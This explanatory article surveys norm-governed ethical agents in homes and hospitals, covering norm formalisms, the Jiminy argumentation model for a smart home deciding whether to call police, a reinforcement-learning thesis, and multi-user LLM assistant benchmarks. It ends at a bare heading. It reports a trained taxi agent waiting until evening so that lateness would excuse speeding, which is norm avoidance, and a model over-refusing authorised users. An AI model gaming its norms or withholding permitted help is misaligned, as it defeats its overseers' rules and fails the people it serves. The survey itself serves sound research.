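# Ethics-aware agents in homes, hospitals, campuses, factories and vehicles

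## What a norm-governed agent is, and why shared physical places are hard for it

An ethics-aware agent is a computer program or robot that takes norms or values into account when choosing its actions. A norm here means a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do under stated conditions. It can come from a statute, a hospital policy, a lease or a family's habits. Researchers study such agents in two fields. Work on normative multi-agent systems uses norms to regulate groups of autonomous programs, and work on machine ethics examines how a machine can reason about right and wrong.

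Pervasive computing puts computers into rooms, objects and vehicles. Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, describes everyday things with a network connection, sensors, some computing power and actuators (parts that act on the physical world). These things may stay in a building or a street lamp for years while their makers change the software over the internet. They also collect data about whoever is near, and a connected light bulb's data can show when somebody is at home.

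*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) observes that most earlier autonomous machines either worked in spaces segregated from people or had no means of damaging their surroundings. Neither safeguard applies to a robot on a hospital ward. Many people around it also have some claim on how it behaves, so it matters who writes its norms, who may inspect or audit what it did, and who may change its settings.

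### The parts of a norm

Suppose a robot carries linen and medicines around a ward, and the nurses want it to stay out of a patient's bay while the patient is undressed. A human porter could follow that instruction as it stands, but a program needs an explicit statement of which robot the rule applies to, when the rule starts and ends, and what happens if the robot goes in anyway.

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write a norm as four items, $(cond;\ Z(\phi);\ d;\ san)$. The condition $cond$ switches the norm on. $Z$ is either $O$, for an obligation, or $F$, for a prohibition, and $\phi$ describes what the agent must bring about or avoid. The deadline $d$ is a state that ends the norm, and $san$ is the sanction. This notation has no slot for the bearer, the agent that the norm binds. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective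 on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, make the bearer the first argument of every obligation. With that addition the ward rule looks like this:

| Part | Ward rule |
|---|---|
| Bearer | the linen robot on the ward |
| Kind | prohibition |
| Condition | the patient in bay 4 is undressed |
| Content | the robot is inside bay 4 |
| Deadline | the patient is dressed again |
| Consequence | the charge nurse receives a report |

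In the four-item notation it is $(undressed_4;\ F(inside_4);\ dressed_4;\ report)$.

A prohibition lapses at its deadline, while an obligation must be fulfilled by its deadline. A duty to bring a medicine within ten minutes ends as fulfilled if the medicine arrives in time and as unfulfilled if it does not. Yan and colleagues add a maintenance condition, so that the duty becomes inactive if, for example, the doctor cancels the prescription. Permissions often need not be stated. In the programming language that Yan and colleagues extend, an agent may do whatever no norm forbids.

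The ward rule still lacks an exception for emergencies. If the patient has collapsed, the robot should not wait outside with the emergency kit. Designers can write this exception into the rule's condition or add a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels the ban. SLEEC rules, which express the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements on a robot, use defeaters.

### Following a rule and reasoning about it

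A machine can comply with the ward rule without representing it internally. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorts machines by the role ethics plays in them. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose effects matter morally, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent can also do this and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

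A ward robot that simply stops at every closed curtain is an implicit ethical agent. If it represents the patient's dignity and safety separately, and compares them when somebody calls for help from behind the curtain, it is an explicit one. A robot with twenty stored rules and an emergency exception could be classed as either, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference is sometimes a matter of degree.

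Moor wanted researchers to aim at explicit agents because implicit ones were too modest a goal and full ones might never exist. He also distinguished competence from authority. Even if a robot were perfectly able to choose a woman's next meal, she could justifiably want to choose it herself. Dennis and Fisher (2024) add in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that explicit systems do not set their own criteria of right and wrong, so the developer or deployer has to make sure that their reasoning is ethical.

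Multi-agent researchers instead classify agents by what they can do with a norm. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022), a norm-unaware agent needs something external to make it comply, such as a door controller that locks the bay. A norm-aware agent can choose whether to comply, given its goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. A value-aware agent can also help make and revise norms, because it can reason about the values they support. On the ward, a value-aware robot might propose that the ban cover its camera as well as its body, because the ban is meant to protect the patient's dignity.

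Kampik and colleagues treat whether a norm is explicit or implicit as a separate question. An explicit norm exists as a text or data structure that people and programs can refer to. An implicit norm shows only in the agent's behaviour, so an outsider cannot check it by reading it.

### Blocking a violation or answering it afterwards

Regimentation makes a violation impossible, for example by locking the bay door or by having a filter in the robot's software delete every plan that passes through the bay. Enforcement by sanction lets the violation happen, then detects it and imposes a consequence. Most of the agent architectures that Yan and colleagues review use regimentation.

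Regimentation, which makes violations impossible, is surely the safer choice for some norms when a robot works among patients. But it can also block a violation that an emergency requires. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of an agent that needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. Regimenting every action is also often difficult or impossible, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015).

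Sanctions require additional mechanisms. Yan and colleagues describe a model with five tasks: detecting an action that a norm regulates, judging it, carrying out the sanction, checking whether the sanction worked, and revising the norms based on experience. In their worked example, an agent named alice has three seconds to reach a goal. If alice fails without an emergency to excuse it, the program creates a fine. Another norm gives an agent named bob two seconds to apply the fine or be removed from the system. The enforcer is therefore also subject to a norm, and somebody has to decide where the chain of enforcement ends.

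A fine also works only if the agent loses something by paying it. Software does so only if its designers subtract the penalty from the score its planner maximises, and such a planner may well factor in the odds of detection. Moor's answer to how anyone would punish a robot is that people can repair it. For a machine on a ward, then, the only effective sanction is probably one on the hospital or the manufacturer.

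Both methods depend on observation. Dell'Anna and colleagues explicitly assume a perfect monitor for every norm, but a monitor on a ward would miss some of what happens. A lock on the bay door has the same weakness, because it works only if a sensor correctly detects whether the patient is dressed.

Norms such as building regulations, lease covenants and carbon budgets already govern buildings, as *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out. The nearest existing software checks a design document for compliance once, before construction. Agents that make decisions every day need their behaviour checked continuously. A component called a runtime enforcer can do this by comparing an agent's actions with its norms during operation, and it can change or block those actions.

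### Norms about information

The ward rule keeps the robot's body out of the bay but does not cover pictures. For those, researchers often turn to contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that people keep their privacy when information flows as the norms of its setting allow. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) notes that the theory does not define privacy as secrecy or informed consent.

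An information flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information is shared). *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) argues that a privacy norm must specify all five and must identify the actors by their roles. For example, a robot (sender) might send a picture of a patient's (subject) wound (type) to the treating nurse (recipient) in confidence (principle). If the recipient were the manufacturer's server instead and nothing else changed, the flow would probably break the ward's norms. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) makes the same point with medical records, which a person may gladly share with a doctor but not with a boss.

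*Context Reasoner* (2025) turns the theory into a test that a program can run. Let $P$ be the set of transmission principles in a context, and let each transfer $x$ in a data flow $F$ consist of a subject, a sender, a recipient and a type of information. The flow complies with the context if and only if

$$\forall x \in F\ \ \exists p \in P:\ p(x) \text{ holds.}$$

As written, the test requires a transfer to satisfy only one of the principles, even if another prohibits it. A ward that lets images go to clinical staff, and separately bars images of undressed patients, would therefore have to word its permissions more narrowly or use a stricter test. The test also works only if somebody has listed the flows, but home devices in particular generate flows that their users don't know about.

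### What a shared place adds

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, asked what would remain difficult even if the dispute over which moral theory is right were settled. They drew six requirements from four families of implemented systems: ethical reasoning has to handle several objectives at once, combine different kinds of evidence, often work in real time, propose actions as well as veto them, stay open to scrutiny, and allow verification. These requirements fit a hospital ward well, although four families is a small base and some of the systems ran on simulators or small laboratory robots.

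Applying the ward rule first requires evidence that a patient is "undressed", and no sensor measures that. Software has to convert continuous readings into a proposition that is true or false, and Charisi and colleagues note that there are many ways to do it. A patient in an open gown, for example, may or may not count as undressed. The surveyed systems mostly avoided this difficulty. Dennis and Fisher found that their case studies used very simple evidence or relied on an oracle that supplied the facts in the right form.

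Mistakes in a physical place are also hard to undo. An administrator can often restore a deleted file, but nobody can undo a fall or the robot's visit to an undressed patient. This is a reason not to rely on sanctions, which come after the harm. Blocking an action can also cause irreversible harm, as when a robot waits outside while a patient chokes.

An adviser to a committee has minutes to decide, while a robot that must step between a person and a hazard has a fraction of a second. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Lab built robots that simulate the consequences of their options before they move. Their first version evaluated every action on a discretised map of the space. A later version, for practical reasons, evaluated only a limited set of actions that the ordinary controller generated, so it could not choose a better action that the controller had not proposed. Dennis and Fisher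 therefore want ethical reasoners that can request further options. Sometimes the reasoner should also ask the person. For example, a home-support robot might confirm that a smoker knows the risks and then leave them alone.

The agent also affects bystanders, who neither own nor operate it and have not agreed to it. A visitor to a hospital ward has signed nothing, and there is no obvious moment to ask for consent when a robot passes in the corridor. Loke raises the concern that smart spaces keep people under continual observation, even if for their own good, and treats freedom from observation as a part of privacy separate from control over one's data.

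Finally, authority may be divided among several parties. *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* (van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, 2015) uses the example of a geofence that alerts a parent when a child leaves a set area. Another family member may not want the child's location shared because the two of them are preparing a birthday surprise for that parent. Or the other parent may come home early and take the child shopping. The rule would then require an alarm, though the child is safe and the alarm would only cause worry. The paper attributes these problems to systems that hardwire one party's norms, and proposes representing norms explicitly so that people can change them and the software can reason about them. How to do this when parties conflict remains unsettled. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists detecting and modelling ethical conflicts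 during operation, both within one stakeholder and between several, as an open research question.

### Inspection, audit and configuration

Inspection means looking at an agent's rules, settings or records. An audit is a systematic check, by someone other than the operator, of whether the agent kept its norms. Configuration means setting or changing the agent's norms, priorities or thresholds. A party can have a good claim to one of these and none to the others. A patient may want to inspect the records to learn why a robot came into the room, but have no claim to reset the rules for the whole ward. Nurses may want to inspect the rules and configure a few things, such as quiet hours. The hospital and the manufacturer both configure the agent, the manufacturer often by remote update. A regulator or an accident investigator would ask for an audit, and perhaps an insurer would too.

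Charisi and colleagues say that designers, users and regulators all need assurance about a machine's behaviour, and that each group needs a degree and form of transparency suited to its purposes. They don't list bystanders, unless regulators act for them.

Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey distinguishes several ways to inspect a robot: reading the documents that set out its rules, getting an explanation after it makes a decision, and reconstructing the decision after something has gone wrong. Investigators would want an event recorder for that reconstruction.

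Reading an agent's rules is a poor substitute for checking its behaviour. Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home whose software applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The house could turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Having the lights on had a utility of −1, for the resources consumed, and people's safety had a utility of +10. In a fire at night, people needed light to get out, so the lights were a causal means to their safety. The software classed the plan as impermissible because it used a negative consequence to achieve a positive one, and the house did not evacuate people. Every line of the model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people asked to approve it would have missed the flaw. They recommend also testing specific scenarios,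 such as whether the house evacuates people in every fire, by day or night and whatever else is happening.

Configuration raises the question of rights most directly. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues would let people in the owner's social circle change the norms if they have appropriate rights, and suggest that people may have to specify norms affecting safety explicitly instead of leaving them to machine learning. Dell'Anna and colleagues show many ways to loosen a rule. For example, someone could make the ward ban apply only while the curtain is open, prohibit only entry with the camera on, or end sooner, once a blanket covers the patient.

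Changing the sanction has a similar effect. In one of their examples, cars face a €10,000 fine for exceeding 15 km/h on a 10 km road. The system's designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes there, but a car that obeys the limit needs 40. Cutting the fine to €5 serves the designer's goal by encouraging drivers to break the limit, but someone who checked only the speed limit would not see the change.

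## A smart home that must decide whether to call the police

A family lives in a house with internal cameras, air conditioning and software that checks the air for dangers such as carbon monoxide. Possessing marijuana is illegal where they live, and the software detects clear signs of it in a teenager's room. The house can do nothing, alert only the adults, or alert both the adults and the police.

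*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) takes this case from an online collection of dilemmas for machines. It uses the case to explain an architecture, named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience, for agents that several stakeholders have a say over. No manufacturer or ministry can keep a person on call for every house, so a software "avatar" stands in for each stakeholder and supplies norms. A reasoning engine builds arguments from the norms and the sensor readings, then looks for arguments that it can accept together. If every stakeholder already approves of an action, the house takes it. For other cases, Liao and colleagues did not want a majority vote, or a rule that the law always outranks the manufacturer or the user always outranks the regulator.

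### Eight norms and five arguments

Each norm carries one or more values, which are the moral goals it serves.

| Norm | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | parents | A child's smoking marijuana counts as bad behaviour | health |
| n2 | parents | If a child behaves badly, alert the parents | responsibility |
| n3 | parents | If a child behaves badly and the parents know, do not alert the police | autonomy |
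| n4 | manufacturer | Do good to consumers | consumers' good |
| n5 | manufacturer | Obey the law | legality |
| n6 | manufacturer | To do good to consumers, do not report them to the police unless the law requires it | privacy |
| n7 | law | A minor's smoking marijuana counts as illegal behaviour | health, legality |
| n8 | law | If there is illegal behaviour, alert the police | legality |

The child adds a claim with no value attached: if the smoking has a medical purpose, n7 does not apply. Norm n8 is stricter than most real law, which seldom requires anyone to report every offence. Whoever writes the law's avatar therefore has considerable influence, and the paper does not specify who that should be. It expects manufacturers and users to write documents stating their own norms, but leaves the form of these documents as an open problem.

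The engine builds five arguments:

- **A**, from the parents: do not alert the police, because the smoking is bad behaviour, bad behaviour goes to the parents, and once they know, the police should stay out of it.
- **B**, from the law: alert the police, because the smoking is illegal and illegal behaviour goes to the police.
- **C**, from the manufacturer: do not alert the police, because that would harm the consumers' privacy.
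- **D**, from the child: if the smoking is medical, nobody should infer that it is illegal.
- **E**, from background knowledge: the smoking is recreational, because an observation shows that it is not medical.

One argument attacks another when accepting it gives a reason to reject the other. A and B attack each other because their conclusions conflict, and so do B and C. D shares B's premise that the child is smoking, but attacks the inference from "smoking" to "illegal" rather than the conclusion itself. E attacks D's assumption that the purpose is medical.

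The manufacturer's norm n6 gives way where the law requires a report, so one could object that C should not attack B. Removing that attack would not change the result, because A also attacks B and so defends C. A more practical gap is that "alert the parents" is not the conclusion of any argument and appears only as a step inside A, although nobody in the example objects to it.

### Which arguments can stand together

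The engine treats the arguments as points in a graph and the attacks as arrows, following a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Let $S$ be a set of arguments. The standard definitions are these:

- $S$ is conflict-free if no argument in $S$ attacks another argument in $S$.
- $S$ defends an argument $x$ if, for every argument that attacks $x$, some member of $S$ attacks that attacker.
- $S$ is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
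- $S$ is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument that it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is a complete extension that no larger one contains.

The procedure for finding the grounded extension starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, which here means only E. E attacks D, so D is out. But E does not affect the conflict between B on one side and A and C on the other, so the process stops. The grounded extension is $\{E\}$, which establishes that the smoking is recreational but leaves open whether to call the police.

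The preferred extensions go further, because they let an argument defend itself by attacking back. B attacks both A and C, and both attack B in return. E removes D, so the two preferred extensions are $\{B, E\}$ and $\{A, C, E\}$. The house should call the police under the first and should not under the second, and nothing in the graph favours either.

Without the observation behind E, nothing attacks D, which then defeats B. The only complete extension becomes $\{A, C, D\}$, and the house does not call the police, without comparing any values. The case for calling them therefore depends on a sensor reading about *why* a teenager is smoking. A camera can detect smoke but hardly a diagnosis. Liao and colleagues assume that the system can turn sensor data into statements of this kind, a task they call a known problem of information engineering.

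### Ranking the values

To choose between the two sets, the engine compares the values behind them. Only A, B and C carry values. The call to the police rests on

$$V_{call} = \{legality,\ health\}$$

and the decision not to call rests on

$$V_{no} = \{responsibility,\ privacy,\ autonomy,\ consumers,\ health\}.$$

The paper assumes this ranking, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, consumers' good, health. A ranking of single values does not yet rank sets of values, so the engine also needs a "lifting principle". The paper offers two. Under the democratic principle, $V_1$ is at least as good as $V_2$ if every value in $V_2$ has a match in $V_1$ that ranks at least as high:

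$$V_1 \succeq_{Dem} V_2 \iff \forall v \in V_2\ \exists v' \in V_1:\ v' \geq v.$$

Under the elitist principle, some value in $V_2$ must rank no higher than anything in $V_1$:

$$V_1 \succeq_{Eli} V_2 \iff \exists v \in V_2\ \forall v' \in V_1:\ v' \geq v.$$

When all the values are ranked in a single order, as they are here, both tests are simple. The democratic principle compares the highest value in each set, and the elitist principle compares the lowest. Legality ranks above responsibility, so the democratic principle selects calling the police. Health is the lowest value in both sets, so the elitist principle results in a tie.

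Now suppose that somebody moves privacy or autonomy to the top of the ranking and changes nothing else. The highest value is then on the side of not calling, and the democratic principle keeps the police out. The elitist principle still gives a tie, since health is still last. If health also moves up one place, so that consumers' good is last, the two principles give opposite answers:

| Ranking | Democratic principle | Elitist principle |
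|---|---|---|
| The paper's: legality first, health last | call | tie |
| Privacy or autonomy first, health last | do not call | tie |
| Privacy or autonomy first, consumers' good last | do not call | call |

Six values can be ranked in 720 different orders. By the paper's definitions, the home calls the police in 120 of them under the democratic principle, does not call in 480, and faces a tie in 120. Under the elitist principle, it calls in 480, does not call in 120, and faces a tie in 120. The results differ because the parents' and manufacturer's arguments together include four values that the law's argument lacks. Their side is more likely to hold both the highest value, which wins under the democratic principle, and the lowest, which loses under the elitist one. The choice of lifting principle therefore matters about as much as the ranking, and the paper gives no reason to prefer either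 principle.

The labels on the norms can also be manipulated, because the architecture doesn't check whether a norm serves the value it is labelled with. Parents have legal duties towards their children, so they could plausibly label n2 with legality as well as responsibility. Under the paper's ranking, the extra label would change the democratic verdict from calling the police to a tie.

### Explaining the call to the family

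Liao and colleagues describe a three-part explanation for the house's decision to call the police. The first part derives the action: the child is smoking, smoking by a minor counts as illegal, and illegal behaviour is reported to the police. The second states that $\{B, E\}$ maximises the extent of agreement over values under the democratic principle. The third explains why each attack on B fails.

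That last part gives the teenager a useful answer. The house rejected the medical argument because an observation showed recreational use, and the teenager can dispute the observation. The parents' explanation is much less useful because it is circular. The house rejected A because it accepted B, and it accepted B because it rejected A, C and D. The manufacturer would get the same circular reply to C. The ranking of values decided the outcome, so a useful explanation would tell the parents that the house puts legality above responsibility, the highest value on their side. The paper partly addresses this by recommending that people be shown the losing set of arguments next to the winning one.

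Calling the outcome an "agreement" also overstates it, since two of the three stakeholders lost and neither changed its position. Still, the record would be useful because a regulator could see which norms, observation and ranking produced the call. Liao and colleagues argue that a formal proof of a machine's behaviour may satisfy a regulator but explains nothing to ordinary people, and their dialogue format is an attempt to give people that explanation. Researchers have since tested when language models would call the police, but the ranking those models use is not written down anywhere.

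### Who sets the order

Everything above depends on a ranking that the architecture must be given. According to the paper, designers know in advance what a system can do and how much damage it could cause. A malfunctioning smart home cannot kill hundreds of people, as a malfunctioning aircraft autopilot can, so its user might be free to set the ranking. For other systems, certification authorities could publish the relevant values and priorities when they approve a product for sale.

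This tells us who might set the order, but not how they should set it. If the user sets it, the parents can put autonomy first, and the law's argument will never win under the democratic principle, which leaves little reason to give the law an avatar. The teenager, who contributed D and whose room is under observation, is unlikely to be the user who sets the order. If a certification authority sets it, the authority decides the marijuana case in advance for every house of that model. Liao and colleagues list the choice of ranking as a main challenge for future work, perhaps to be met with a further layer of argument about the values themselves. They also point out that a user who writes norms last, having seen everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

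The journal version drops the ranking of values. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, decline to build in any global order of values or stakeholders, on the ground that people may not agree on one. Their system works through up to four levels and can stop as soon as no conflict between obligations remains:

1. It works out each stakeholder's conclusions separately and checks whether they clash.
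2. It puts all the arguments into one graph, so that they can attack each other.
3. It pools the norms themselves, so that one argument can combine norms from several stakeholders.
4. It applies its own norms about which stakeholder takes priority in which circumstances.

The worked example is now a smart speaker in Norway that has detected signs of a serious danger to society. Legal rules require the device to obey the law, and anyone doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The user wants the speaker to protect privacy but also to report grave dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when it detects such a danger, and adds that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

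At level 1, each of the three stakeholders disagrees with the other two. Level 2 narrows the choice to two packages: collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy. At level 3, the manufacturer's statement about registration combines with the law's norm about the GDPR to produce an argument that neither had made alone, and the number of packages rises to three. (In a variant where the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy, level 3 resolves the disagreement.) At level 4, the system uses three norms to rank the stakeholders. The law ranks above the manufacturer whenever a device collects data, and above the user if there is a critical danger. If there is none, the user ranks above the law. The speaker then complies with the law and the GDPR, and reports the danger.

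This is an improvement in two ways. The system uses a priority only after the other methods have failed, and the priority can depend on the situation. But the outcome still turns on it. If the norm for critical dangers put the user above the law, the same definitions would have the speaker protect privacy, comply with the GDPR and report nothing. A footnote in the article states that the source of these priority norms depends on the domain and that the authors assume them as given. So the assumption has moved from a ranking of values to a set of rules about stakeholders, which is at least easier for a layperson to read. (Rulebooks for automated cars use priorities as well, but rank the driving rules themselves.)

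Liao and colleagues do not rework the marijuana case in the article, and it is unclear whether the new version would settle it. One of their suggested priority norms lets the law override everyone else when a life is in danger, but that would not apply to a teenager smoking in a bedroom. If a conflict remains after all four levels, the system can either let the agent choose freely or pass on the obligations from a conflict-free selection of packages. Liao and colleagues say they cannot give a definitive rule for making that selection.

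In a short summary of the article, Liao, Pardo and colleagues explain that designers don't settle the conflicts before the product ships, even though they have to foresee the sensitive situations, because stakeholders change over a device's lifetime. Keeping each stakeholder's norms separate lets an operator add or remove a party, and shows which party supported which decision. The journal version also makes each stakeholder's norms public so that the others can scrutinise them, and considers an off switch that users could use to disengage the adviser. None of the stakeholders' norms, including those of the law, would then constrain the house.

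### Pinocchio as a learning agent

Neither paper reports an experiment with a working house or speaker. The closest thing to a test is Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. It is not independent, since van der Torre supervised it and Slavkovik sat on the committee.

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, keeps the avatars and the argument graphs. Jiminy uses them to pick out acceptable actions before the agent acts, whereas the avatars in π-NoCCHIO judge the result afterwards, and the agent learns from their verdicts by trial and error. For each norm, the avatars build a graph of reasons for and against applying it in the current situation. If the norm survives in the grounded extension and the agent has not complied, the agent receives a signal of −1. During training, the agent estimates the expected reward and expected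 violations of every action. It then chooses the most rewarding of the actions with the fewest expected violations.

In one example, a self-driving taxi near a waiting customer can stop on the road (expected reward 100, one violation), drive at 70 km/h (80, one violation), drive at 50 km/h (60, no violations) or drive at 30 km/h (40, no violations). It drives at 50 km/h because it picks the highest expected reward among the actions with the fewest violations, however large the rewards of the other actions.

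The thesis gives three reasons for departing from Jiminy. Building and evaluating arguments in real time takes a lot of computation. Jiminy also cannot learn from consequences, so it may approve an action that makes a worse violation unavoidable later. Finally, a manufacturer may not want its norms and commercial arrangements stored in a product where others can read them. In π-NoCCHIO, the company can remove the avatars after training, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident. Alcaraz thinks reconnecting them should require something like a search warrant. This reverses the journal version's policy on inspection, since a family could no longer look up why the house treats a norm as binding. Even the reconnected avatars would show only which norms applied at the time, and the agent's reasons for acting would remain hidden in its learned estimates.

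A human operator can also change the configuration by forcing a norm on or off for the agent's next step. The designers can exempt sensitive norms from this, partly to defend against hackers.

The tests took place in a simulated taxi world of ten squares by ten, with two stakeholders (a taxi company and law enforcement) and three norms: keep off the pavement, do not speed, and do not stop on the road. Pedestrians had no avatar, although the pavement norm presumably exists to protect them. After two million training steps, the agent scored 77 points without a violation, close to the maximum of 79 possible without breaking a norm. It also obeyed the speed limit when the experimenters randomly switched it back on in situations that would normally have excused speeding. A variant that allowed one violation cut across the pavement for a higher reward, as Alcaraz had expected.

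When the experimenters removed the penalty for taking time before collecting a passenger, the agent waited until evening. A taxi with a passenger counted as late then, and lateness was an accepted excuse for speeding. The agent broke no norm and scored the maximum of 140.5. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and devotes a later chapter to countering it.

These experiments do little to resolve the marijuana problem. π-NoCCHIO has a procedure for deadlocks. If two arguments attack each other and the grounded extension cannot settle the conflict, a strict ranking of stakeholders breaks the tie. If that fails too, the norm does not count as binding, so a house trained this way would learn that it may ignore a duty on which its stakeholders are deadlocked. But none of the three argument graphs in the taxi world contains a mutual attack, so the grounded extension settled every case and the ranking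 was never used.

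## A language-model assistant that serves a whole household

The house in the marijuana example had written norms and a separate software avatar for each stakeholder, but a newer kind of home assistant has neither. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to reply to what people write or say. Residents tell it what they want in ordinary speech, which makes it much easier to instruct. But developers train these models to serve one person at a time, and homes often have several residents.

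### How a language model controls a home

A language model only produces text, so it needs a device interface: a list of the operations that each device accepts, and software that carries out the operations the model writes down. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, describes one in detail. Its simulator, HomeEnv, represents a home at time $t$ as

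$$\mathcal{H}_t = (R,\ D,\ \phi,\ X_t,\ S).$$

$R$ is the set of rooms, $D$ the set of devices, and $\phi$ assigns each device to a room. $X_t$ holds the current settings and sensor readings, and $S$ lists the operations that each device accepts.

Suppose a resident complains of the cold and wants the rooms she usually uses to be as warm as they were last night. The model queries the temperatures and finds the heaters. It then searches its memory, a stored record of past conversations and preferences, for her usual rooms and last night's setting. Finally, it writes a command for each heater, such as setting the target to 21 degrees. HomeEnv rejects the command if the heater doesn't support this operation or if 21 is outside its range.

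Residents can also set up automations, which are commands stored with a trigger. For example, an automation might turn on the hall lights whenever a sensor detects movement at night. An automation keeps working after the conversation ends, so it is in effect a small norm a resident has written for the house.

HomeEnv's range check is a form of regimentation, but it protects only the device. The device records list names, types, rooms, settings and operations, but not who may use each device. If a parent and a six-year-old both asked the assistant to unlock the front door, the interface would accept the command in both cases, so any difference in treatment would have to come from the model.

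*SMH-Bench* contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. GPT-5 wrote them and human annotators reviewed them. In most tasks that involve operating devices, a model fails if it changes a device it should have left alone. Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 85.2% of tasks when it could query the home step by step. It succeeded on 94% of single commands but only 64% of automations. No model exceeded 70.7% on automations, even when given a summary of the whole home. Automation errors are probably worse than they look, because a faulty automation can go unnoticed until something triggers it, whereas a resident notices at once if the wrong lamp comes on.

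Larger homes were harder, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's score reportedly falling from 95.3% in simple homes to 83.8% in a home with 135 devices. These figures are hard to reconcile with its overall average in the same setup, because both are above that average of 83.5%. The 95.3% equals its score on single commands, so the comparison may cover only those.

### Several people in one user's place

Each task in that test has one person's instruction and one person's memory. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace this single-user setup to how developers train the models. A training conversation normally has one slot each for the developer's instructions, the user and the assistant. If three people speak, the software labels their words with their names and puts them all in the user slot. Training on human feedback then typically reduces people's preferences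 to one score, which cannot show when one user gains at another's expense.

Yang and colleagues describe the task of serving $N$ users as choosing, from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of permitted actions, the action $a^{*}$ with the highest weighted benefit:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}}\ \big[\, w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a)\, \big].$$

$U_i$ measures how well the action serves user $i$, given that person's private information and level of authority. The weight $w_i$ is that user's priority. A policy determines which actions belong to $\mathcal{F}$, given the information that the users share. It forbids the agent to satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from somebody with more authority, or to reveal private information without permission. Both the weights and the policy have to come from outside the model. In a home with two parents, a teenager and a lodger,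 probably nobody has set the weights or written the policy. The Jiminy house had the same problem, because it needed a ranking of values.

Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, tests 26 models on three tasks with simulated office workers. In the first, the model receives conflicting instructions, for example from a chief executive who wants to halt a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. It must choose which instructions to accept and carry them out. In the second, it controls access to confidential data such as salaries, which it should give only to authorised staff. In the third, it arranges a meeting among people who may not reveal all their constraints at once. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100. The first column is an F1 score, which drops when a model accepts invalid requests or rejects valid ones.

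| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Help to authorised users | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

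The best models choose well between conflicting requests when the order of authority is explicit, but their privacy scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed almost nothing to the wrong people, but it also often failed to answer people who had a right to the information. A home assistant like this might refuse to tell a parent whether a child had come home. Claude Sonnet 5 had the opposite problem of disclosing too much, and its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. That decline matters in a home, where the same few people talk to the assistant for years.

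Newer models were not always better at choosing among requests. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4. Strict marking, which gave no credit for malformed output, may explain some of the difference. Still, a manufacturer that replaced the model by remote update could change whose request the assistant chooses, even if nobody edited a rule.

Two features of the benchmark make it easier than a real household. Every message carries the correct speaker's name, whereas a home assistant first has to work out who is talking, perhaps from a voice in a noisy kitchen. The benchmark also gives simulated users authority levels from 1 to 10, which real families do not have. Yang and colleagues stress that they are not recommending this fixed hierarchy. They think authority should come from an explicit, auditable policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users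 should be able to contest a decision. In a home these grounds can favour different people, for example when one person bought the bedroom speaker and another sleeps in the room.

They also want authorisation checks outside the model, and a record of each user's state that others can audit. People may deliberately mislead an assistant, which is another reason not to rely on the model to judge who may do what.

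### Secrets in a shared conversation

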